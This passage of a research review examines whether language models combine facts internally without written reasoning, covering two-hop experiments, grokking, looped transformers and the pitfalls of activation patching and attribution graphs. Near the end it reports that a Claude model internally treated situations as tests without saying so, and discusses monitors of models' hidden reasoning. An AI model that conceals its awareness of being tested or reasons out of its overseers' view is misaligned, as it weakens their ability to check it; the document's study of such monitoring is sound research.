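sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

The inputs 4, 9 and 6 give 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, and then 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves a remainder of 23 after division by 50.

On two-hop problems like this one, the researchers could read the intermediate result, here 37, throughout the hidden steps. The last input, 6, went separately and directly to the position where the model gives its answer, and the model combined the two only there. Activation patching confirmed this. When the researchers corrupted the second input, restoring a vector at the start of the hidden steps recovered every answer. When they corrupted the last input, restoring vectors in the hidden steps recovered none, while restoring one at the answer position recovered them all.

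The model also formed both intermediate results on three-hop problems. From four hops on, the researchers could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results, which the model still combined with the final input. On 31-hop problems, Liang and Pan varied the number of hidden steps from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7. Neither change reliably produced a longer sequence of steps, so a shortage of computation can't be the whole explanation.

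The problems themselves made it possible to skip early steps. With remainders after division by 50, multiplying by 25 gives 0 if the previous result was even and 25 if it was odd, so nothing else about the earlier steps matters. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no multiplication loses information in this way, and the model has to keep track of all the earlier steps. Its accuracy was 44% with 50 but only 9% with 41, where the late intermediate results were also no longer readable. Models that wrote out their steps got every problem right with either divisor.

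The researchers also trained ordinary transformers on the task, without hidden or written steps. A three-layer model formed each intermediate result in turn as it read the next input. The researchers couldn't read these results in a five-layer model, so a deeper model doesn't necessarily learn a more orderly sequence of steps.

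## Can a model join facts it learned separately?

Researchers who test a model on real facts can't rule out that its training text contained the combined answers, even if they use a filtered dataset such as SOCRATES. If they invent the facts instead, they know that no other text links the first entity to the answer. If they also teach the two facts separately, a model that answers more accurately than chance must have joined them.

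*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this on pretrained models, using 693 invented chains that each link a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned the models on each fact in separate training examples, with 30 wordings per fact so that the models would learn the fact and not just a sentence.

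For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer. Training on these questions could teach the models a general method for answering them. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models also assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another question. A model that had partly joined the facts should have favoured the right city a little, even when it answered wrongly.

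The researchers then tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. One addressed where the facts were stored, since a model can't use the second fact if it is stored in a lower layer than the first. They trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model stayed close to chance. They had reason to expect this. If storage order were the only problem, facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so the original model should have got about half the answers right.

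The other remedy rewarded the model for forming the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correctly formed bridge entity would have been enough.

Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two forms of the bridge. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from "Hay" as a word it has just read. The two-hop question requires the model to use the output of the first lookup as the input of the second. The experiment on writers' names in Qwen2.5-7B pointed to a similar problem.

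### When one of the facts is real

The first version of the paper suggested that language models might be fundamentally unable to combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. It added that this could make AI systems easier to oversee, because they would have to plan in text that people can read. The latest version, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, drops this general conclusion. It reports the same failure, but also a new experiment in which a model succeeded.

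The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that each linked an invented person to something real. For example, one fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model about the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala.

Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of those facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out its steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, or roughly 30% of those for which it knew both facts. No text connected Nadia with Odersky, so the correct answers are clear evidence that the model joined facts it had learned separately, though unreliably.

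The models also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of reasoning because "Showing" came after "Russ" in the relevant documents, so the models could have learned to associate them directly. With both facts in the prompt, a model can use attention to match them without recalling either from its weights.

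The revised paper warns that tests can overstate or understate this ability. A model may answer questions about real facts from memory, and it may fail on invented facts because they were taught in an artificial way. The researchers couldn't explain why a single real fact made such a difference, but experiments on small models suggest one possible reason.

### Generalising long after memorising

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each entity. The training data contained all 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The researchers built these questions from only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own.

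After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training data right. Until then, its accuracy on new questions built from the 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions built from the remaining 5%, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

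The logit lens and activation patching showed that, after the improvement, the layers up to layer 5 found the bridge entity and stored it at the position of the first relation. The layers above combined it with the second relation to find the answer. Before the improvement, the bridge was already readable at layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer, so the model learned the second hop late.

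Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much a model has to store. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, or 313,600 items, while a model that chains facts needs at most 80,000, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the solution with less to store, and a stronger penalty made the improvement come sooner.

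The model also learned to answer new questions sooner when its training data had more two-hop questions per single fact, because memorising them all is harder. With 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the artificial world while keeping this ratio fixed did not speed up learning.

The need for two copies would also explain the failure on the remaining 5%. Copying a fact into the upper layers reduces the training loss only if the fact serves as a second hop. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how much information transformers can store, and its results also suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions, unless it writes out the steps.

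Some questions that need two facts don't pose this difficulty. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, it looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. Neither lookup depended on the other's result, so the model needed only one copy of each fact. It also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

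A later paper, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), studied transformers that share weights between layers. On familiar kinds of data, a model followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and grokking seemed to fit memorised facts into an existing structure. The paper also reports that grokking and the two-stage circuit can each occur without the other, so late improvement isn't a reliable sign that a model is chaining facts.

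### It depends on the second fact

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts had appeared in combination during training, or neither had. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions with one fact of each kind, and found that the model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training data, and then learned to answer new questions built from facts it had seen in combination. Much later, it learned to use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first in the chain, but never as the second.

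To confirm this, the researchers removed some facts from the second position in every training question. The model then failed on new questions that needed these facts second, although it could still use them first. It also learned to use facts sooner if they appeared second more often. Seeing the single facts on their own was less important. A model trained only on two-hop questions still learned to answer new ones, but more slowly.

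*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examined the reason for this asymmetry in an eight-layer model trained for 3.5 million steps. In the table, "practised" facts are those that appeared in training both alone and in two-hop questions, while "isolated" facts appeared only alone. In the test set names, I stands for practised and O for isolated. The last column is for a modified model that uses its layers twice.

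| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| Test-OI | isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Test-IO | practised | isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

The researchers first tested whether the model represented a bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. They replaced the layer-5 vector for the bridge in one question with a vector for the same entity from a different single fact. In a question about John Lennon's wife, for example, this would mean replacing the "Lennon" from "the performer of 'Imagine'" with the "Lennon" from "the father of Sean Ono Lennon". If the model still answered correctly, it could use the two vectors interchangeably. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model depended on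 it.

Early in training, most of these replacements failed. Vectors from practised facts began to work at about the time accuracy on Test-II rose, and vectors from isolated facts began to work later, when accuracy on Test-OI rose. An isolated fact can therefore serve as the first hop once it produces the bridge in a form the upper layers can use.

Ye and colleagues observed the same convergence when they compared the directions of the vectors. The vectors for isolated facts came to match those for practised facts when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were. With practised facts, the logit lens identified the bridge 92% of the time even in the memorising stage, when the model couldn't yet answer new questions.

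### Naming an entity and reasoning from it

The bridge forms correctly even in Test-IO and Test-OO, so the failure must occur in the next step. Suppose a model learns the single fact that Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono. Its lower layers retrieve Ono from "Lennon" and "wife", so its upper layers only have to turn the vector for Ono into her name. In a two-hop question about the wife of the performer of "Imagine", the lower layers retrieve Lennon and the upper layers have to retrieve Ono, which they did not learn to do from the single fact.

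Two experiments in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* support this explanation. In one, the researchers used a linear map to predict the model's final vector from its layer-5 vector. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts and much less accurate for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than convert a finished answer for single facts.

In the other, they blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. The model could still recall most single facts when its last position couldn't attend to the entity. But accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when that position couldn't attend to the bridge.

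The researchers also repaired the fault directly by giving layers 6 to 8 extra training on the isolated facts, using internal vectors for the entity and the relation in place of words. This training included no new two-hop questions, but accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially. The model had already learned to chain facts and lacked only these ones in a form its upper layers could use.

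These results could explain what happened with Russ and Nadia. Both facts about Russ were invented and appeared only alone, as in Test-OO. The fact about Nadia also appeared only alone, but it came first, and the fact about Scala came second. Ordinary text may well have given the model practice in moving from an indirect description of Scala to its creator, which would make this a case of Test-OI.

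Ye and colleagues suggest that their results are linked in this way to the failures of large models, but they didn't trace the link inside a large model. If the explanation is right, a model should struggle when the first fact is real and the second is invented. The experiment with Nadia can't test this because the invented fact always came first.

### Using the same layers twice

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends its vectors through a block of layers and then through the same block again. This builds in the step that back-patching performs by hand. In the looped version of the eight-layer model, layers 5 to 8 have the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The first pass finds Lennon. The second pass starts from Lennon and "wife" and can find Ono because it reuses the weights that store this fact.

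Shared weights help only if the block can use its own output as input. Training encourages this because the same weights have to process both the original words and the first pass's output. The researchers compared the bridge vector at layer 5 with the vector that layer 1 forms when the model reads the entity's name. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

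The improvement was smaller on natural-language questions that the researchers wrote from Wikidata facts. A looped GPT-style model got 79% right on Test-IO and 66% on Test-OO. The size of the gain in the artificial world is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives 84% for Test-OO but an appendix gives 60%.

To find out why looping works, they also trained the upper four layers of an ordinary model directly on the input vectors for each individual fact. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on Test-IO, but it fell to about 6% on Test-OI and reached only 4% on Test-OO. Evidently, giving the upper layers the facts is not enough if this disrupts the common form in which the lower layers supply the bridge.

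Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, that looping lets a model combine isolated facts. A four-layer model that ran once failed completely on questions that required combining them. With two passes, it learned to answer them after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model does as much computation as two passes through the four-layer model, but it failed at the second hop even when it had formed the right bridge.

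A looped model can also make more passes when it answers than it made in training. Kohli and colleagues found that this let models follow longer chains than any they had trained on. But too many passes made the predictions worse, which limited how long a chain the models could follow.

Other results suggest that looping only partly fixes the problem. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped model fitted its training data perfectly but was far from perfect on new two-hop questions, especially those outside the training distribution. The bridge was available before the second pass, and the block had learned each individual fact, so the remaining errors can't come simply from facts being stored in the wrong layers. The researchers then tested whether the model does better when the bridge looks more like the vector for an input word.

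### What longer chains cost

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training longer chains require. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data included every individual fact and some of the possible questions of one chain length. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that gave over 80% accuracy on new questions.

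| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions the model needed by ten, although that number was a smaller share of all possible questions. The paper describes this growth as exponential but tests only three hop counts. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, the number of questions needed grew fivefold from two hops to three and fourfold from three to four.

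The main cause was the number of ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible pairs but 160,000 possible sequences of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples, though it still had to join four facts.

The order of training also mattered. When the model started with two-hop questions and moved on to longer ones in stages, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. With staged training, the model first built the lookups for short chains in its lower layers, then added later hops on top of them.

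Activation patching on the trained four-hop model showed it finding one entity after another. The first bridge had most of its effect in layer 1 and the second in layers 2 and 3, while later entities mattered in higher layers. Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, a model answering k-hop questions needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH) layers,

where p, d and H are again the bits per number, the size of the vectors and the number of heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question names.

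The minimum number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops, but it is tiny for any realistic question. For a model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, it exceeds one layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that models need more layers for chains of three or four facts therefore comes from the experiments. These show how one kind of model learned to do the task, and other methods might need fewer layers.

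### Inferring a fact that no example states

Models can sometimes combine information from many separate training examples without being taught how. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. No example named the city, but the model could then identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it. This result seems hard to reconcile with a model's failure to join two simple facts about Russ and Hay.

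*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes an explanation for such results. The model already represents Paris and has circuits that use this representation to answer many kinds of question. Fine-tuning causes the model to add a vector that points towards this representation when it processes the code name. To test this, the researchers trained a single vector directly and added it to one layer's MLP output at the code name. The model could then generalise in much the same way.

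On this account, the model does most of the combining during training. Training on each distance moves the same vector towards Paris, so when someone asks about the code name, the model already has a familiar entity to start from. Nothing in training rewards the model for connecting Russ with Showing, so it has to combine the facts that link them when it is asked. The explanation also depends on the model already knowing the concept, as it does with Paris but not with Hay.

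The same account may also explain changes in a model's behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two examples from earlier studies. One model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its code as insecure. Another, fine-tuned on 19th-century names for birds, began to act as if it lived in that century. A vector for an existing concept, such as the 19th century, could produce this kind of broad change.

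A small model can also infer missing facts without prior knowledge of the world. In a harder version of their comparison task, Wang and colleagues left out some entities' values and gave the model only some of the comparisons between these entities and others. After extended training, the model answered 99.3% of new comparisons correctly. The researchers examined it and found that it had inferred most of the missing values, although it had not been directly trained to do so.

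### From small models to large ones

The small models let researchers control exactly which facts appear together, but their training data is very simple. In the work by Wang and colleagues, the facts are random and each entity is usually a single token. Real facts form patterns, and ordinary text presents them in many more ways. Ye and colleagues say that large models probably combine their knowledge differently and describe their own findings as preliminary guidance.

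Some results have also held in more realistic settings. Yao and colleagues found that versions of GPT-2 with up to 770 million parameters still needed large amounts of data, as did models already trained on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues point out that their circuit could explain why Yang and colleagues found better evidence for the first hop than for the second in LLaMA-2. Looping also helped with facts from Wikidata, though less than in the artificial world.

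The need for a second copy of each fact may be less of an obstacle in large models. Hochman and colleagues found deeper retrieval paths, so ordinary training may already place many facts where a second hop can use them. A long delay may not be necessary either, since it almost disappeared in the small models when the training data contained enough two-hop questions.

Newer models' success on questions about Tesla's age and the chemical elements is compatible with the small-model results, because many texts could have given a model practice in going from an indirectly described atomic number to an element's name. To test whether such practice is necessary, researchers would have to control how often a large model sees each fact as a second hop during its original training.

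## How far the methods can be trusted

In a small transformer trained on invented facts, researchers know what the training data contained and can examine almost every part of the network. In a commercial model, they have no independent record of how it reached the answer "Austin", so a wrong account of the mechanism can pass every test they run. Other researchers have since found specific ways these tests can mislead, and most of these problems have at least a partial remedy.

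### Readable information that doesn't decide the answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku often gave the wrong answer even though its internal activity usually indicated the right one. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but when the prompt also suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. A feature that normally marks the correct option was still more active on that option in 93% of cases, so a researcher who looked only at this feature would have expected nearly twice the actual accuracy.

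Results from trained probes can also be misleading. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the state, from an internal vector. If the vector identifies only the city, the probe can learn which cities are in Texas, so its success doesn't show whether the model has inferred the state. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on cities that weren't in its training data, where memorising which cities are in Texas doesn't help.

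The opposite error is to conclude that something is absent because a tool can't read it. For example, Sonnet 4.5 used line lengths in a form that the Jacobian lens didn't detect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a revised Jacobian lens, which mostly discards noisy groups of activations, finds intermediates more reliably than the original.

### When a patch creates the effect it finds

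The usual answer to these problems is to intervene, but an intervention can produce the expected answer along a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then calculates

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

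The output always equals x, which reaches it only through h₃. Changing h₁ does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would, but h₂ is always 0, so the path through h₂ is dormant.

Suppose the input is 3 and a researcher patches in information from a run where it was 7, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each and changes h from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output is now 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. The researcher might conclude that this direction carries the input, although h₃ still has its old value.

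Such accidents can easily happen in real MLP layers. Each one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and looked for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in the intended way. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

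| What the researchers patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| Only the part of this direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer doesn't normally pass on the information that the DAS direction appeared to contain. The third row supports this, because removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the effect. If the direction were genuine, this should have made little difference. However, Makelov and colleagues judged the direction in the residual stream to be genuine after further experiments.

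The same argument bears on ROME, the method that made GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of change ROME makes to an MLP matrix. A ROME edit can work by activating a dormant path, which would explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the first point in their original paper. In their toy network, a change of coordinates makes the suspicious direction look like the genuine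 one, so the distinction between them is artificial there. They argue that such a change in a real model would have to mix activations from different components.

The dispute casts little doubt on the main experiments on bridge entities. These experiments swap "spider" for "ant" in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely.

### How a part can do more than the whole

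It is odd that one direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole vector that contains it (123.6%). Such results are common. On a benchmark called CausalGym, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain the excess with a simple sum. Let Δ be the difference between the vectors from the two runs, and let w measure how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each direction. If the researcher splits Δ into two parts at right angles, then approximately

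w · Δ = w · Δ(part) + w · Δ(rest).

If patching the whole vector has an effect of 1 and patching one part of it has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. Patching the part alone has a larger effect because it leaves out the rest, which would have partly offset it, so the larger effect doesn't show that the part is a purer version of the concept.

Standard DAS always rewards a larger effect, so it favors directions that produce one. In a task with film reviews, patching along a DAS direction just before the output of a small Qwen model had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They got similar results across fourteen models. Inside the network, standard DAS also found effects at places where patching the whole vector had no significant effect. Tanyel and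 Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-vector result next to any learned one, since copying a whole vector involves no training.

This criticism applies less to the Texas and spider swaps, because the researchers didn't train the replacement to produce a particular answer. But choosing the attempt with the largest effect is a mild form of such training, so the criticism applies more to experiments that keep the best of many attempts, such as back-patching between every pair of layers or trying seven combinations of features for each pair of states.

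### Unnatural activations and hidden backups

In the toy network, no ordinary input can produce the patched vector (5, 2, 3), because h₂ is 0 for all ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions also push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also trigger behaviour the model would not otherwise show. The paper reduces the problem by penalising unnatural activations during training, but only in simple settings, and it offers no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

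*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a test is hard to develop because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there is nothing to check the test against. Researchers can still favour changes of normal size and make predictions that an unintended path would be unlikely to satisfy, as in the arithmetic swaps in Sonnet 4.5.

Interventions can also hide a real effect. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others, who found that components that normally do little can take over when researchers disable an earlier one. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and a later head adds 2 only when the first is missing. Disabling the first head lowers the score by just 1, which understates its importance. Researchers can correct for this by holding the later head at its normal output, which reveals the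 full drop of 3, or by disabling both heads. Such backups are a particular concern in factual recall, given the second paths that Hochman and colleagues found.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The way researchers build attribution graphs helps to explain why Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts.

Because researchers correct the simplified copy's errors on each prompt, the match between its output and the original's is no evidence that the two work the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model, the graph's predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. That is a problem for two-hop questions, where the bridge may have to influence an answer that forms many layers later. The checks in their case studies were also coarse, because they usually changed several features at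 once, tried different layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace them back further. In one example, the model refused a request written in scrambled letters and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

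Graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can be part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and other features switch them off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model responds differently to Michael Jordan and to the invented name Michael Batkin, researchers have to add these features to the graph for Jordan, which would otherwise leave them out.

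Even the features that do appear can have misleading labels. Ameisen and colleagues at first made several mistakes in labeling the arithmetic features. For example, they thought a feature for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They noticed these mistakes because they could check every possible addition, but no such check exists for features about Texas or preeclampsia.

Holding attention patterns fixed can leave the most interesting step out of the graph. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Later work at Anthropic partly filled this gap by finding attention heads that match the feature for a correct option with a feature for needing an answer, and then copy the option's letter forward.

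The same approach explained much of the drop in accuracy on the 129 questions. A competing pair of features lowered the heads' attention to the correct option, so the heads often copied the wrong letter. Suppressing one feature of that pair brought accuracy back to 93%. But suppressing the other feature on the correct option didn't work consistently, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

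Most open tools still hold attention fixed, although OpenMOSS has redrawn the Dallas graph with attention included. Draye and colleagues list fixed attention as the first limitation to address in the software they released in 2026.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, so even the last step towards a common word seems to involve different features in different contexts. A graph for a prompt about Dallas can't show that the model handles one about El Paso the same way, which has to be tested separately.

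Some of these problems come from the simplified copy and may be avoidable. Arora and colleagues found the Dallas circuit among the model's own neurons, without training a copy. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread the early evidence against interpreting neurons, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, collected reactions ranging from euphoric to indifferent, and concluded that the work was valuable but that some people had greatly oversold it. Readable neurons would remove the error nodes and some of the labelling problems, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

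### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even flawless measurements might not single out one explanation. For example, a network that computes whether exactly one of two switches is on could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Alternatively, it could check for "first on, second off" and for "first off, second on", and accept either. Both procedures give the same output on every input. A network with enough spare units may contain one group of units that fits the first procedure and another that fits the second.

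In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and searched them exhaustively. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could support several interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, they found that more than one algorithm could match the same network, and that an algorithm could match different parts of it.

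In the Dallas question, the path through "Texas" and the shortcut both lead to "Austin", so a test that only checks whether a circuit gives the right answer might accept either. Replacing Texas with California distinguishes them, because the two then predict different answers. More varied interventions can rule out many candidates, but more than one may always remain. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Any circuit that lets someone reliably predict or control a model may be enough for that purpose.

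Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper problem with testing whether a network follows an algorithm. Such tests need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers change a variable, translate it back into activations and check the output. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will fit any network to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

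The Dallas example shows how a map can supply knowledge that the model lacks. A model might have memorised the capital for each city without ever representing states. A sufficiently complicated map could translate its vector for Dallas into two variables, "Texas" and "city number 1". If a researcher changes the first to "California", the map translates the pair back into the vector for Los Angeles, and the model recalls Sacramento directly from Los Angeles. The model then passes the test for two-step reasoning even though all the knowledge about states is in the map.

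Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores this way on the task with Mary and John, using language models with random weights that couldn't do the task. An obvious fix is to allow only simple maps, such as single directions in the residual stream. This makes the test meaningful again, but it assumes that models store concepts in that form. The restriction may also be too loose. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the map has learned the task. Running the same procedure on a random network is a useful control.

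### What shared benchmarks can settle

Until recently, most groups tested their methods on their own prompts and with their own measures, so it was hard to tell which method worked better. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks and models. One part tests how well methods find the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other tests how well they find where a model stores a particular variable.

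A common test like this can help settle some practical disputes, such as whether a new kind of feature isolates concepts better than existing ones. In the second part of the test, DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble the features in attribution graphs, did no better than ordinary neurons.

A benchmark can't show that the highest-scoring method has found what the model uses, because the score has the same weaknesses as the experiments. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined CausalGym, which measures how strongly a patch changes the output. They concluded that DAS outscored whole-vector patching because of the excess its training creates, not because it had found a better location. MIB and other benchmarks also report results for whole-vector patching, so readers can make this comparison. Counting how often the answer changes makes the problem harder to see, since a patch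 that pushes an answer much too far counts the same as one that pushes it just far enough.

MIB's tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but no two-hop questions of the Dallas type. A benchmark for those would ideally include models whose mechanism is known, some trained to chain facts and others to memorise the combined answers. Researchers could then test whether they can use a method to distinguish the two kinds. The small models trained on invented facts come close to this, but a method that works on them might not work on a model thousands of times larger.

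### Questions and models the evidence doesn't cover

Most of the evidence concerns short factual questions with a single right answer and an intermediate step that fits in one word. Such questions are easy to score, and the Jacobian lens can read only single tokens. Many studies also keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, so we learn much less from them about how the model reasons when it answers incorrectly.

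People often ask models to do things these studies don't test, such as reach a judgment from ten reports that disagree. The preeclampsia example comes closest, but its symptoms pointed fairly clearly to one diagnosis. Studies of prompts that contradict a model's memory usually set one false statement against one remembered fact, so they don't address the harder question of how a model judges which of several sources deserves more weight.

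The evidence on long documents is also incomplete. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested long prompts, and Liu and colleagues studied questions that draw on several passages, but neither covered summarising an argument that runs through a whole document.

The models studied are also dated. The Dallas graph comes from a small commercial model released in 2024, and much of the work on depth used LLaMA 2, GPT-J and Pythia. Even Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the swap experiments, is well behind the systems of late 2026. This matters because the ability being studied has improved. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A newer model might use the same mechanisms more reliably, or it might have learned others.

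### From full explanations to descriptions in words

In the statement, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey also announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult. One reason for the change is that written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Another is that investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it misbehaved.

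Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they can measure whether their methods help.

Anthropic has had more success with translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which uses two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of an internal vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't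 mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools avoid the one-word limit of the Jacobian lens, so they could help with questions whose intermediate steps are whole ideas. But training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, and even an accurate description doesn't establish that the model uses the information.
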